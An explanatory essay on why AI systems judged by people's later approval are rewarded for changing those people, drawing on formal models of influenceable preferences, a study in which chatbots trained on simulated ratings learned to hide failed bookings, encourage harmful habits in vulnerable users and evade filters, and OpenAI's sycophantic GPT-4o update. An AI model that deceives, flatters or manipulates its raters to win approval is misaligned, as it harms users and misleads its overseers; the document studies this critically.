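# Judging AI by People's Approval Afterwards When the AI Can Change Those People

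## Judging an agent after it has acted

For many jobs, the only available measure of how well an AI system did is what people think of the result, and people can give their opinion at different times. A company might take a user's instructions in advance, count the user's clicks along the way, or send a survey a week later. An objective that scores behaviour by a judgment from after the interaction is an *ex post* objective. Such objectives are common, and include star ratings at the end of a chat and counts of how many users come back within the month. Similar judgments are used outside computing, as when a psychiatrist who treated a patient against the patient's will points out that the patient was grateful later.

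A person who judges an agent after it has acted has already been through the interaction, so if the agent changed that person, the verdict partly measures the change. An agent with enough power over people could score well by changing them into people who approve, whatever else it did for them.

### Policies, rewards and human feedback

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off, and its policy might be "on below 70, off otherwise". A reward function gives a number to each action and its result. In this example, the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it isn't. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with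 a more or less random policy, tries different actions, and shifts towards those that brought more reward.

Nobody can write a short rule for what makes a good answer to "should I take this job?" Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the rule from people instead. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's judgments of its outputs, often by asking which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Lambert calls the reward it uses "at best a proxy" for what developers want.

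When the reward represents a person's evaluation, the agent can also change the target, because the target is in that person's mind, whereas a heater can't change the thermostat's target of 70°F. Even a single answer can change the target, since the rater reads the answer before rating it.

### Alice and her assistant

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It's already unclear what the assistant should do, and a human friend would face the same problem.

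Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original request, calms her down, and supports a steady diet of junk food. Alice ends up genuinely content and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

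The assistant got its good verdict by changing Alice, and the food is no healthier than before. In a different version of the story, a doctor examines her and finds that diet has nothing to do with her illness. She again drops her old rule, orders the burger and is content, but this time most people would say she has good reason to be. Her final verdict is the same in both versions, so someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which one happened.

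Carroll and colleagues use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A plainer name is "evaluator state", written θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so Alice in January and Alice in June can score the same burger differently. Influence is a difference between how θ develops when the agent acts and how it would have developed if the agent had done nothing.

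That comparison is needed because people also change without an assistant's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys the evidence for this. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice gets closer, even though they have learned nothing new. Alice might have drifted back to fast food without an assistant, and that part of the change would not count as the assistant's influence. It is hard to tell how large that part is in practice, because nobody can observe what Alice would have done without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is also difficult to define what "doing nothing" means for a real system.

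### Before, during and after

Holding the assistant to what Alice wanted at the start would protect her first instruction, but it would also preserve any mistakes she made then. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers fit it to the preferences that a user called Charlie has on the first day. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

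One could instead score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Alice would score the burger while she is hungry, and the hour after it while she has indigestion. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this.

The remaining option is to ask the person at the end of the interaction. The pure form of this option, the final-reward objective, scores the whole interaction with the reward function the person has at that point. This is attractive for two good reasons.

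The more obvious one is that the results are in. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the example of a shopper who likes a chatbot's optimistic advice, buys the product, and regrets it. The value of advice lies mostly in what happens when someone follows it, and a rating from before that point rests on a forecast, one that the chatbot itself has just helped to shape. It follows that "after" is a matter of degree. A rating that the shopper gives as the chat window closes comes after the interaction but before the parcel, so it has very little of the advantage that makes late judgment appealing. (Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters simulated outcomes first.)

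At least one large developer has been moving toward judging its AI over a longer period. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the failure on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. By August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had promised better measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

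The other attraction of judging afterwards is that second thoughts are often better, and people often rely on this when they make decisions. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, recalls choosing between working on a philosophy paper and going to the movies. She could see that if she worked that evening, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should work. This looks like excellent reasoning. It might seem to rest, roughly, on the principle that if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference for something later, you should prefer it now, provided your later self won't be in a worse position to know the facts or to judge what matters.

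Harman shows why the provisos matter by imagining a drug that warps your perception, leads you into terrible choices, and leaves you happy with those choices and glad you took it. That later gladness is no reason to take the drug. Harman thinks reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it" can go wrong even when the later attitude is sensible. In some decisions, a person can predict that they'd be glad of whichever option they took, so the same reasoning would support both acting and not acting.

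### What can change between the act and the verdict

At least four things can be different by the time someone gives a verdict.

The person may know more later. A homeowner finds out in January whether the roofer did a good job in August. Late judgment is worth having because of this change, the only one of the four with a straightforward claim to improve the verdict. But whether the verdict improves depends on where the new information comes from. Harman also describes an explorer whose expedition will expose her to enough misleading evidence to convince her that she has made an important discovery and that the trip was worthwhile. She will come home with more evidence but a less accurate opinion. An agent that controls what people find out afterwards can mislead all of them in the same way.

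Even a person who has lived through every minute of something can judge it on the few they remember best. A family might have ten good days at the seaside and a wretched journey home, then tell their friends about the journey. If a rating depends on what the rater remembers, an agent can put its effort into the memorable parts and neglect the rest.

A person's values can also change. Someone might join a choir to please a friend and two years later care a great deal about singing in tune. Harman gives an example with more at stake, in which a person who likes their own tendency to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves, knowing that service will make them more respectful of authority and that they will come to value the change. The later self's approval can't show whether that self is a better judge or just a different one, because the change would produce approval either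 way.

Simply making a choice can also change people's values. Kanwal and Tran report a long line of experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. The effect occurs most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. An agent that gives recommendations could, it seems, easily exploit this, because an undecided user who is steered to almost any option may approve of it somewhat just from having chosen it.

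Finally, some people may no longer be there to ask. A gym that surveys its members in December gets no answers from those who quit in February. Average approval can therefore rise without anyone changing their opinion. If five of a service's ten users would rate it 9 out of 10 and the other five would rate it 3, the average is 6. If the second group leaves, the average rises to 9, although the service hasn't improved for anyone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to readers with extreme views and put off moderates. The departures can register as better performance in a recommendation system that learns from the readers who remain.

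### Self-fulfilling objectives

An objective is self-fulfilling if an agent can meet it by changing the judge instead of improving what is judged. Alice's assistant had such an objective. The idea also applies beyond satisfaction scores. Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its accuracy by getting better at prediction, or by changing its users, or the mix of users, until they are easier to predict. The developers wanted the first, but both count equally under their metric. Training on human feedback has the same problem, since an agent can satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

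An agent is at fault when it changes people in ways that raise its score without serving the purpose behind the score. Affecting people isn't a fault in itself. For example, a system that warns drivers of a coming collision is meant to make its own predictions false.

An agent with a self-fulfilling objective also won't necessarily exploit it. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive existing and a learner acting on it, and they built a simple test of the difference. A program had to predict two random numbers, and zero was always the best guess for the current round. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, so a program could accept a worse score now to make its task easier later. Programs trained by ordinary methods didn't use this trick. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and regularly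 replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. With this loop, programs could end up using the trick often, even though the scoring rule hadn't changed.

In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how far a real news feed changes its readers' interests. It does show that a harmless-looking change in training method can bring out behaviour that the objective already rewarded. Training keeps the versions of the agent that score higher, including those that do so because they happen to shift people, so manipulation can arise even if no one intends it and the agent has no concept of it.

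### Actual and hypothetical approval

A natural response to the Alice story is that we should judge the assistant by what Alice *would* think if she knew everything relevant, including how it had changed her mind, rather than by what the contented Alice says at the end.

Philosophers have developed this idea into theories of what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing work by Connie Rosati, summarises "full information" accounts, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. *On the limits of idealized values* defines a broader family of such views, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization. AI developers use standards of this type too. *Claude's Constitution*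 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, calls a user's reliance on the model acceptable if it is reliance the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may be quite happy never to learn how to write it.

Soothing the real Alice doesn't change what a fully informed Alice would say, which is a large advantage. But nobody can ask the fully informed Alice, so somebody has to decide what counts as full information and then guess her answer. Carroll and colleagues point out that picking one evaluator state as the correct one is already a moral choice, and that people may never be able to reach the states they aspire to. Rosati's own objections begin from the idea that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. *On the limits of idealized values* doubts that hypothetical selves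 have any authority over what you value unless you choose to give it to them.

Every case below concerns actual approval, meaning a rating, survey answer, return visit or thanks that a real person gave after the agent had acted on them. People often treat actual approval as evidence of hypothetical approval, and it frequently is. A satisfied customer who has used a product for a year will probably say something close to what a well-informed customer would say. Alice's satisfaction would be the same sort of evidence only if the soothing had left her at least as good a judge of her diet as she was before.

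## Final-reward objectives in a formal model of changing preferences

Whether the soothing left Alice as good a judge as before depends on facts about her, but the effect of using her verdict in a training objective can be calculated. Carroll and colleagues calculate such effects in a model small enough to follow by hand. In their main example, a system repeatedly decides whether to show conspiracy content to a user called Bob.

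### The model

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. It has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

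$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states and $A$ is the set of actions, as in an ordinary MDP. $\Theta$ is the set of evaluator states the person can be in. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score the person would give in evaluator state $\theta$ to an action $a$ that changed the world state from $s$ to $s'$. $T$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next evaluator state, so one action can change both the situation and the person who will judge it.

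Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person was in a different state. For example, someone who isn't being manipulated can object to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it.

It may seem simpler to treat θ as one more fact about the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either leaves open whose opinion counts at each step or quietly settles it in favour of the person's opinion at that moment. Three of the objectives they compare differ only in this respect. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the score that a person in state θ gives to step $t$, counting from 0. For an interaction of $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon, the totals are:

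$$\text{Real-time reward: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)$$

$$\text{Initial reward: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)$$

$$\text{Final reward: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

The best policy under an objective is the one with the highest expected total. In the last formula, the judge is the person in state $\theta_H$, after the final action has affected them.

In the model, a policy influences the person if it makes some sequence of evaluator states more or less likely than it would be under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. The agent doesn't have to be trying to influence the person. If an agent were rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happened to change people, Carroll and colleagues would still say that the objective creates an incentive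 to influence.

A news feed has to show something, so it can't do nothing. When Carroll and colleagues model one, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for teaching software may be a human tutor. A program that changes a pupil a lot compared with silence might change them no more than a tutor would.

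### Bob and the conspiracy content

Doing nothing is easy to define in Bob's case, because it is one of the system's two options at each step. The other is to show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system does nothing, he is back in his natural state by the next step. Nothing else in the world changes. Bob's scores for a single step depend on which state he is in:

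| Who is judging | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even when he has stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues made up the scores, choosing ones that Bob might plausibly give if asked in each state. The example can therefore show what an objective can reward, but not how often this happens in real systems.

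Bob starts in his natural state. The totals for always influencing him and for always doing nothing are:

| Objective | Policy | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Always influence | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Real-time reward | Inaction | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Always influence | −100 | −200 | −300 |
| Initial reward | Inaction | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Final reward | Always influence | 100 | 200 | 300 |
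| Final reward | Inaction | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob lowers the total at first but raises it later. Natural Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores each later one at 100. After two steps the total is zero, which is less than the system would have earned by leaving him alone. After three steps it is 70 ahead of leaving him alone, and each further step adds 90 to that lead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change only once and can't change back. If that person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average the agent could get without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

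Under final reward, influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing even with a horizon of 1. The system shows Bob the content once, he becomes a believer, and the believer scores that exposure at 100. Had the system done nothing, natural Bob would have scored the step at 10.

This is because the final-reward totals for always influencing Bob do not include natural Bob's −100. If he scored being influenced at −1,000 instead, influence would need thirteen steps rather than three to beat inaction under real-time reward. The final-reward totals would not change. Carroll and colleagues say that final reward is even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than real-time reward, because it leaves out the person's earlier opinions.

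An agent can also change people without showing or telling them anything. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, based on the video game *Overcooked*, a robot and a human cook together. Each dish needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The human gets up to one point of enjoyment per delivery, depending on how much they like that task, and doing a task makes them like it more. Someone who starts with no interest in delivering onions is halfway to full enthusiasm after one delivery and three-quarters of the way after two. Each dish then brings three points to a human who loves delivering onions, compared with one point to a human who loves delivering plates. A robot scored by final reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions.

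The same problem can arise when a learner is supposed to be finding out what to aim for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. The child expects a reward of 10 under the banking goal and 1 under the medical one. If the child already knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can expect the highest reward by asking their mother. The child appears to be seeking advice but is choosing the goal that is easier to score well on. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" when the learner's actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up with.

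### Better results and more generous judges

A little algebra shows what an agent can gain under final reward. Write $V(\theta, \pi)$ for the total score that a person in state θ gives to everything that happens under policy π. Let $\theta_{\text{with}}$ be the person at the end of the interaction with the agent, and $\theta_{\text{without}}$ the same person at the same time if the agent had done nothing. The agent's gain over inaction is $V(\theta_{\text{with}}, \pi) - V(\theta_{\text{without}}, \text{noop})$, where "noop" is the inaction policy. Adding and subtracting the uninfluenced person's score for what the agent did gives

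$$\underbrace{V(\theta_{\text{without}}, \pi) - V(\theta_{\text{without}}, \text{noop})}_{\text{improvement, by the uninfluenced evaluator}} + \underbrace{V(\theta_{\text{with}}, \pi) - V(\theta_{\text{without}}, \pi)}_{\text{change of evaluator}}$$

For Bob with a horizon of 1, the improvement is −100 − 10 = −110, so the system has made things much worse in the opinion of the Bob who would have resulted had it acted otherwise. The change of evaluator adds 100 − (−100) = 200. The sum is 90, which is the difference between the table's values of 100 and 10.

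Final reward gives the same credit for an increase in approval whether it comes from a better outcome or from a change in the person judging it. Similarly, a restaurant that wants better comment cards can improve the food or serve diners more wine before handing out the cards. If it sees only the average score, it has no reason to prefer improving the food unless that costs less.

The change-of-evaluator part can reflect learning as well as manipulation, because an evaluator state includes beliefs. If Alice scored the burger higher because of what a doctor had told her, that increase would also count as a change of evaluator. An objective that removed this part would therefore also discard everything the agent had helped the person learn.

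The identity also subtracts one evaluator's score from another's, which makes sense only if both use the same scale. Suppose influenced Bob scores everything 300 points lower, giving conspiracy content −200 and inaction −400. He still prefers the content by the same 200 points, but final reward now favours leaving him alone at every horizon, since 10 is greater than −200. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons between a person's different selves mean anything, and Carroll and colleagues try not to take a side.

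An agent can also earn more reward by making a person score every action more generously. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who ordinarily scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts this person into a state in which they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Yet under real-time reward, the best policy is to influence them at every step except the last, because the agent earns more from the higher scores.

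With final reward and the same numbers, the best policy is to do nothing until the last step, as both selves would wish, and then influence the person before the verdict. Over three steps this scores 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, compared with 15 for leaving the person alone throughout, even though both selves think the last step was a mistake. This resembles a result of Armstrong and colleagues, who show that an agent with a riggable learning process may accept a guaranteed loss by the standards of every goal it might end up with, to end up with the one it prefers.

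One could defend these objectives by saying that the scores are wrong, and that if turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist were that bad, natural Bob should have given it a number large enough to outweigh all the later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, natural Bob could respond, and so on without end. Under final reward, the defence fails even without this escalation, because natural Bob's scores don't count once the system has changed him, however large they are.

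### The same numbers for a welcome change

An objective can reward an agent for changing its judge without being faulty, because changing people is often the purpose of the job. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may be their good influence on people. Similarly, a music appreciation course fails if it doesn't change how its students judge music.

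They test this objection with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Energised Diana even endorses being nudged when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

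Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, so at a horizon of 1 final reward favours nudging Diana for the same reason that it favours showing Bob conspiracies. Many readers will think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores can get both cases right, since it must give the same answer in each. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, because a person who doesn't want to be bothered may be entitled to be left alone.

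The identity can't settle the matter either. It gives Diana the same figures as Bob, an improvement of −110 and a change of evaluator worth 200. It can also be written with the influenced person as the reference. Energised Diana thinks the nudge improved things by 200, and having her judge inaction, instead of tired Diana, lowers the score by 110. The total is still 90. Using the uninfluenced person as the reference seems right for Bob but odd for a student, whose opinion of the course is worth least before taking it.

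Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, since it leaves out how each person changed. They reply that a developer who learns scores from people's feedback is unlikely to capture everything relevant, and could easily end up with nearly identical scores for a Bob and a Diana. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgments shift over time, also concludes that developers need to understand the mechanism behind a shift. A gradual drift might mean that someone has stopped weighing all the information in front of them, or that they are still working out what they think. Only the second is a clear reason for an AI to follow the later judgments.

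Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran an experiment that resembles both Bob's story and a benign version of it. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first of four studies, with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Nearly all the theories were false, so the chatbot moved one group away from the truth about as far as it moved the other towards it.

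Participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy afterwards rated the chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who had heard the case against it, and found the chatbot more collaborative. This doesn't prove that the chatbot had made them rate more generously. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so the chatbot that argued against a theory was also contradicting them, and people may simply prefer agreement. The researchers had also told the model what to argue, so the study doesn't show that a model trained on ratings would mislead people without being told to.

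The two groups did differ in how the chatbot had persuaded them. Costello and colleagues checked its main factual claims with another AI system and found that 26.5% were clearly false when the chatbot argued for the theories, compared with 11.8% when it argued against them. They also gave the misled participants a second conversation that corrected the falsehoods, after which belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. These findings bear on whether the first change in belief was legitimate, and they could not have come from the participants' original ratings.

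### What initial reward costs

In the table of totals, initial reward favours leaving Bob alone, which seems right, but that result depends on his preferences at the start. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he later returns to his natural state and wants them to stop, the best policy is to ignore him and make him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again every few months might not help, because if he is still a believer, he will ask for more conspiracies.

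An assistant that keeps serving a person's initial preferences can even drive the person to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it and scores each step of his new life at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still goes by the preferences he had before he tried it. The −10 could be any number, however low, so there is no limit to how miserable this policy could make him.

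Final reward does better than initial reward in some cases. In the paper's model of a news feed, clickbait appeals to users at first and then leaves them disillusioned. The best policy under initial reward serves clickbait to a user who hasn't yet learned better, while the best policy under final reward serves real news. Disillusioned users judge more harshly, so the agent would get less final reward by changing users this way.

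### Why Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward

The closest match to final reward in chatbot training would be a system that learned from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of each conversation. Carroll and colleagues discuss this as a possible variant of RLHF. Standard RLHF, which compares single answers, is harder to fit into the model.

Carroll and colleagues treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as one step. Each token shifts the annotator's evaluator state a little, and the annotator scores the whole answer from the state reached at its end. The annotator scores the alternative answer in the same way and picks the one with the higher score. If an answer wins the annotator over, it therefore does so before the annotator scores it. Carroll and colleagues think this can help explain the flattery and deception that researchers have found in trained models. Without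 special precautions, they argue, training may push a model to persuade annotators by any available means, including sounding authoritative or hiding information.

The comparison rests on several idealisations. It assumes that annotators return to the same starting state before reading each answer, although someone who has just read one answer will often read the next with the first in mind. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating every token as a possible change in preferences is "somewhat stretching" the idea. For RLHF and other methods alike, they also assume that a model can work out a person's evaluator state from the situation, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers enough different starting points. When these last three assumptions fail, the reward model blends many people in many states. The researchers doubt that this helps, because a blend nobody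 designed is unlikely to balance those people's earlier and later selves correctly.

Bob also scores the same system that changes him, but annotators are often not the people the model will serve. A paid annotator may be rating answers to a stranger's question, so training directly pressures the model to influence the annotator. Users are affected only if what influences annotators also influences them.

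Carroll and colleagues offer another reading, in which a whole reply counts as one step. Standard RLHF then looks short-sighted, because it optimises only the next reply, not the rest of the conversation. Whether that makes it safer depends on which version of the reader gives the score. Influencing Bob earns −100 if he scores the reply by the preferences he had before reading it. If he scores it by the preferences he has afterwards, influencing him earns 100, and the objective is the same as final reward with a horizon of 1. In practice, annotators rate a reply after reading it.

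## Training chatbots on users' ratings

A traveller asks a chatbot to book a flight and then rates it. The chatbot can earn a thumbs-up in three ways, and the company that runs it sees the same rating each time. It can book the flight, which serves the traveller. If the booking system is down, it can claim to have booked the flight anyway, which misinforms the traveller. Or it can talk the traveller out of going, which changes what the traveller wants.

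Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, because users give them for free and, unlike most paid annotators, know what they wanted. But a chatbot often has a lot of information about its user, from the conversation or from stored notes on earlier ones, so training on these ratings can lead it to tailor its behaviour to the person doing the rating.

### An experiment with simulated users

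In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early test of where training on users' ratings can lead. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another language model, usually a second copy of Llama, played the users in place of real people.

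After each reply, the simulated user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulated user gave it, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 3 counted as 6. They then treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. It needs only examples of good and bad replies, which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because users rarely see two answers to the same question. KTO made the model's replies more like the good examples and less like the bad ones. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. To measure harm separately from approval, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations for particular behaviours, such as hiding an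 error.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a bad habit, such as gambling, and a strong wish to give in to it | Encourage the habit |
| Political questions | Asks about an issue in a way that gives away their own opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a ticket, room or table, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Hide the failure, claim success or cast doubt on the plan |
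| Action advice | Asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they go ahead | Leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the model's replies, and the original model had behaved well in most of the settings. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model described this as a kind of temporary loan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Harmful behaviour also increased in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

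False claims about bookings misinform the user, and so does leaving out the risks of smoking. Casting doubt on a trip comes closest to changing what the user wants. Therapy talk is harder to classify, because the simulated users already wanted encouragement and the model gave it to them, though it did them no good.

Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They considered the older term "feedback tampering" but thought it better suited to deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in a person's values. They thought the models mostly exploited existing flaws in how users rated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on ratings can produce misinformation and pandering, but weak evidence that it can produce lasting changes in what people want.

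### Singling out the vulnerable

In the first experiments, every user gave ratings that a model could exploit. That is realistic for a failed booking, since no user could see the failure. It is less realistic for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement they know is bad for them. So the researchers mixed vulnerable therapy users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, with users whose profiles suggested that they made their own decisions.

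Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. This earned the highest ratings overall, because the vulnerable users rated the encouragement highly but the other 98% would have been annoyed by it.

The model could learn to target certain users even without the word "gullible" in their profiles. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the researchers removed the word and made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red, and it learned this faster than before. In another version, users had no profiles and both kinds opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It made many more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users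 and 20% of conversations with the others.

Harm that affects few users is easy to miss. If a chatbot misbehaves with only 2% of users, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Complaints may not reveal it either, because the affected users are the ones giving high ratings.

### How well the safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, using published human judgments about harmful and harmless answers. Even when this data made up to 75% of the training set, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. Without the added safety data, the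 manipulative models often scored about the same on them as the original model, and the differences disappeared where only 2% of users were vulnerable.

The researchers also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a yes-or-no question, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

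In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. This happened even though the judge had access to the error messages and explicit instructions that hiding them was deceptive. The filter made misinformation less rewarding, but the model could still earn good ratings by changing what the user wanted, which is harder for a judge to recognise. In therapy talk, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that the judge had let through.

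Reading the model's reasoning was not much of a safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case they wrote, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the man asking about it, and the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

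### What simulated users can show

Simulated users can show that a training method will find a weakness in people's ratings if it exists, but not how common the weakness is. Williams and colleagues built some of the weakness into their simulations, where the booking tool always failed and users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it. They accept that this is unrealistic but argue that a small minority of real users plausibly do rate in exploitable ways, which is all the 2% result requires.

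A simulated user can also hold a believable conversation and then give a rating unlike one a person would give. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes introducing faults into simulated users to see what difference they make. One fault makes the user approve work that has errors or missing parts, while its messages stay polite and on topic. Another makes it lenient towards one particular agent.

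The simulation also leaves out most of what happened to Alice, whose assistant gradually soothed her into contentment. Each simulated user was a language model that took part in one or two exchanges, with no later period in which its preferences could settle. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models didn't become much more harmful than they did with one or two. The researchers suspect that their method was too weak for longer conversations. Carroll and colleagues proved for a simple case of their formal model that longer interactions increase the reward for influencing users, but that prediction remains untested here.

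Later work has found a similar pattern with other simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The study doesn't replicate the rating experiment, because its models were competing for an audience instead of advising the person who rated them. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions.

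### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after that experiment, OpenAI released a flattering GPT-4o update, which it soon withdrew. The effect was milder than in the experiment, but it reached a very large number of real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores each response with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

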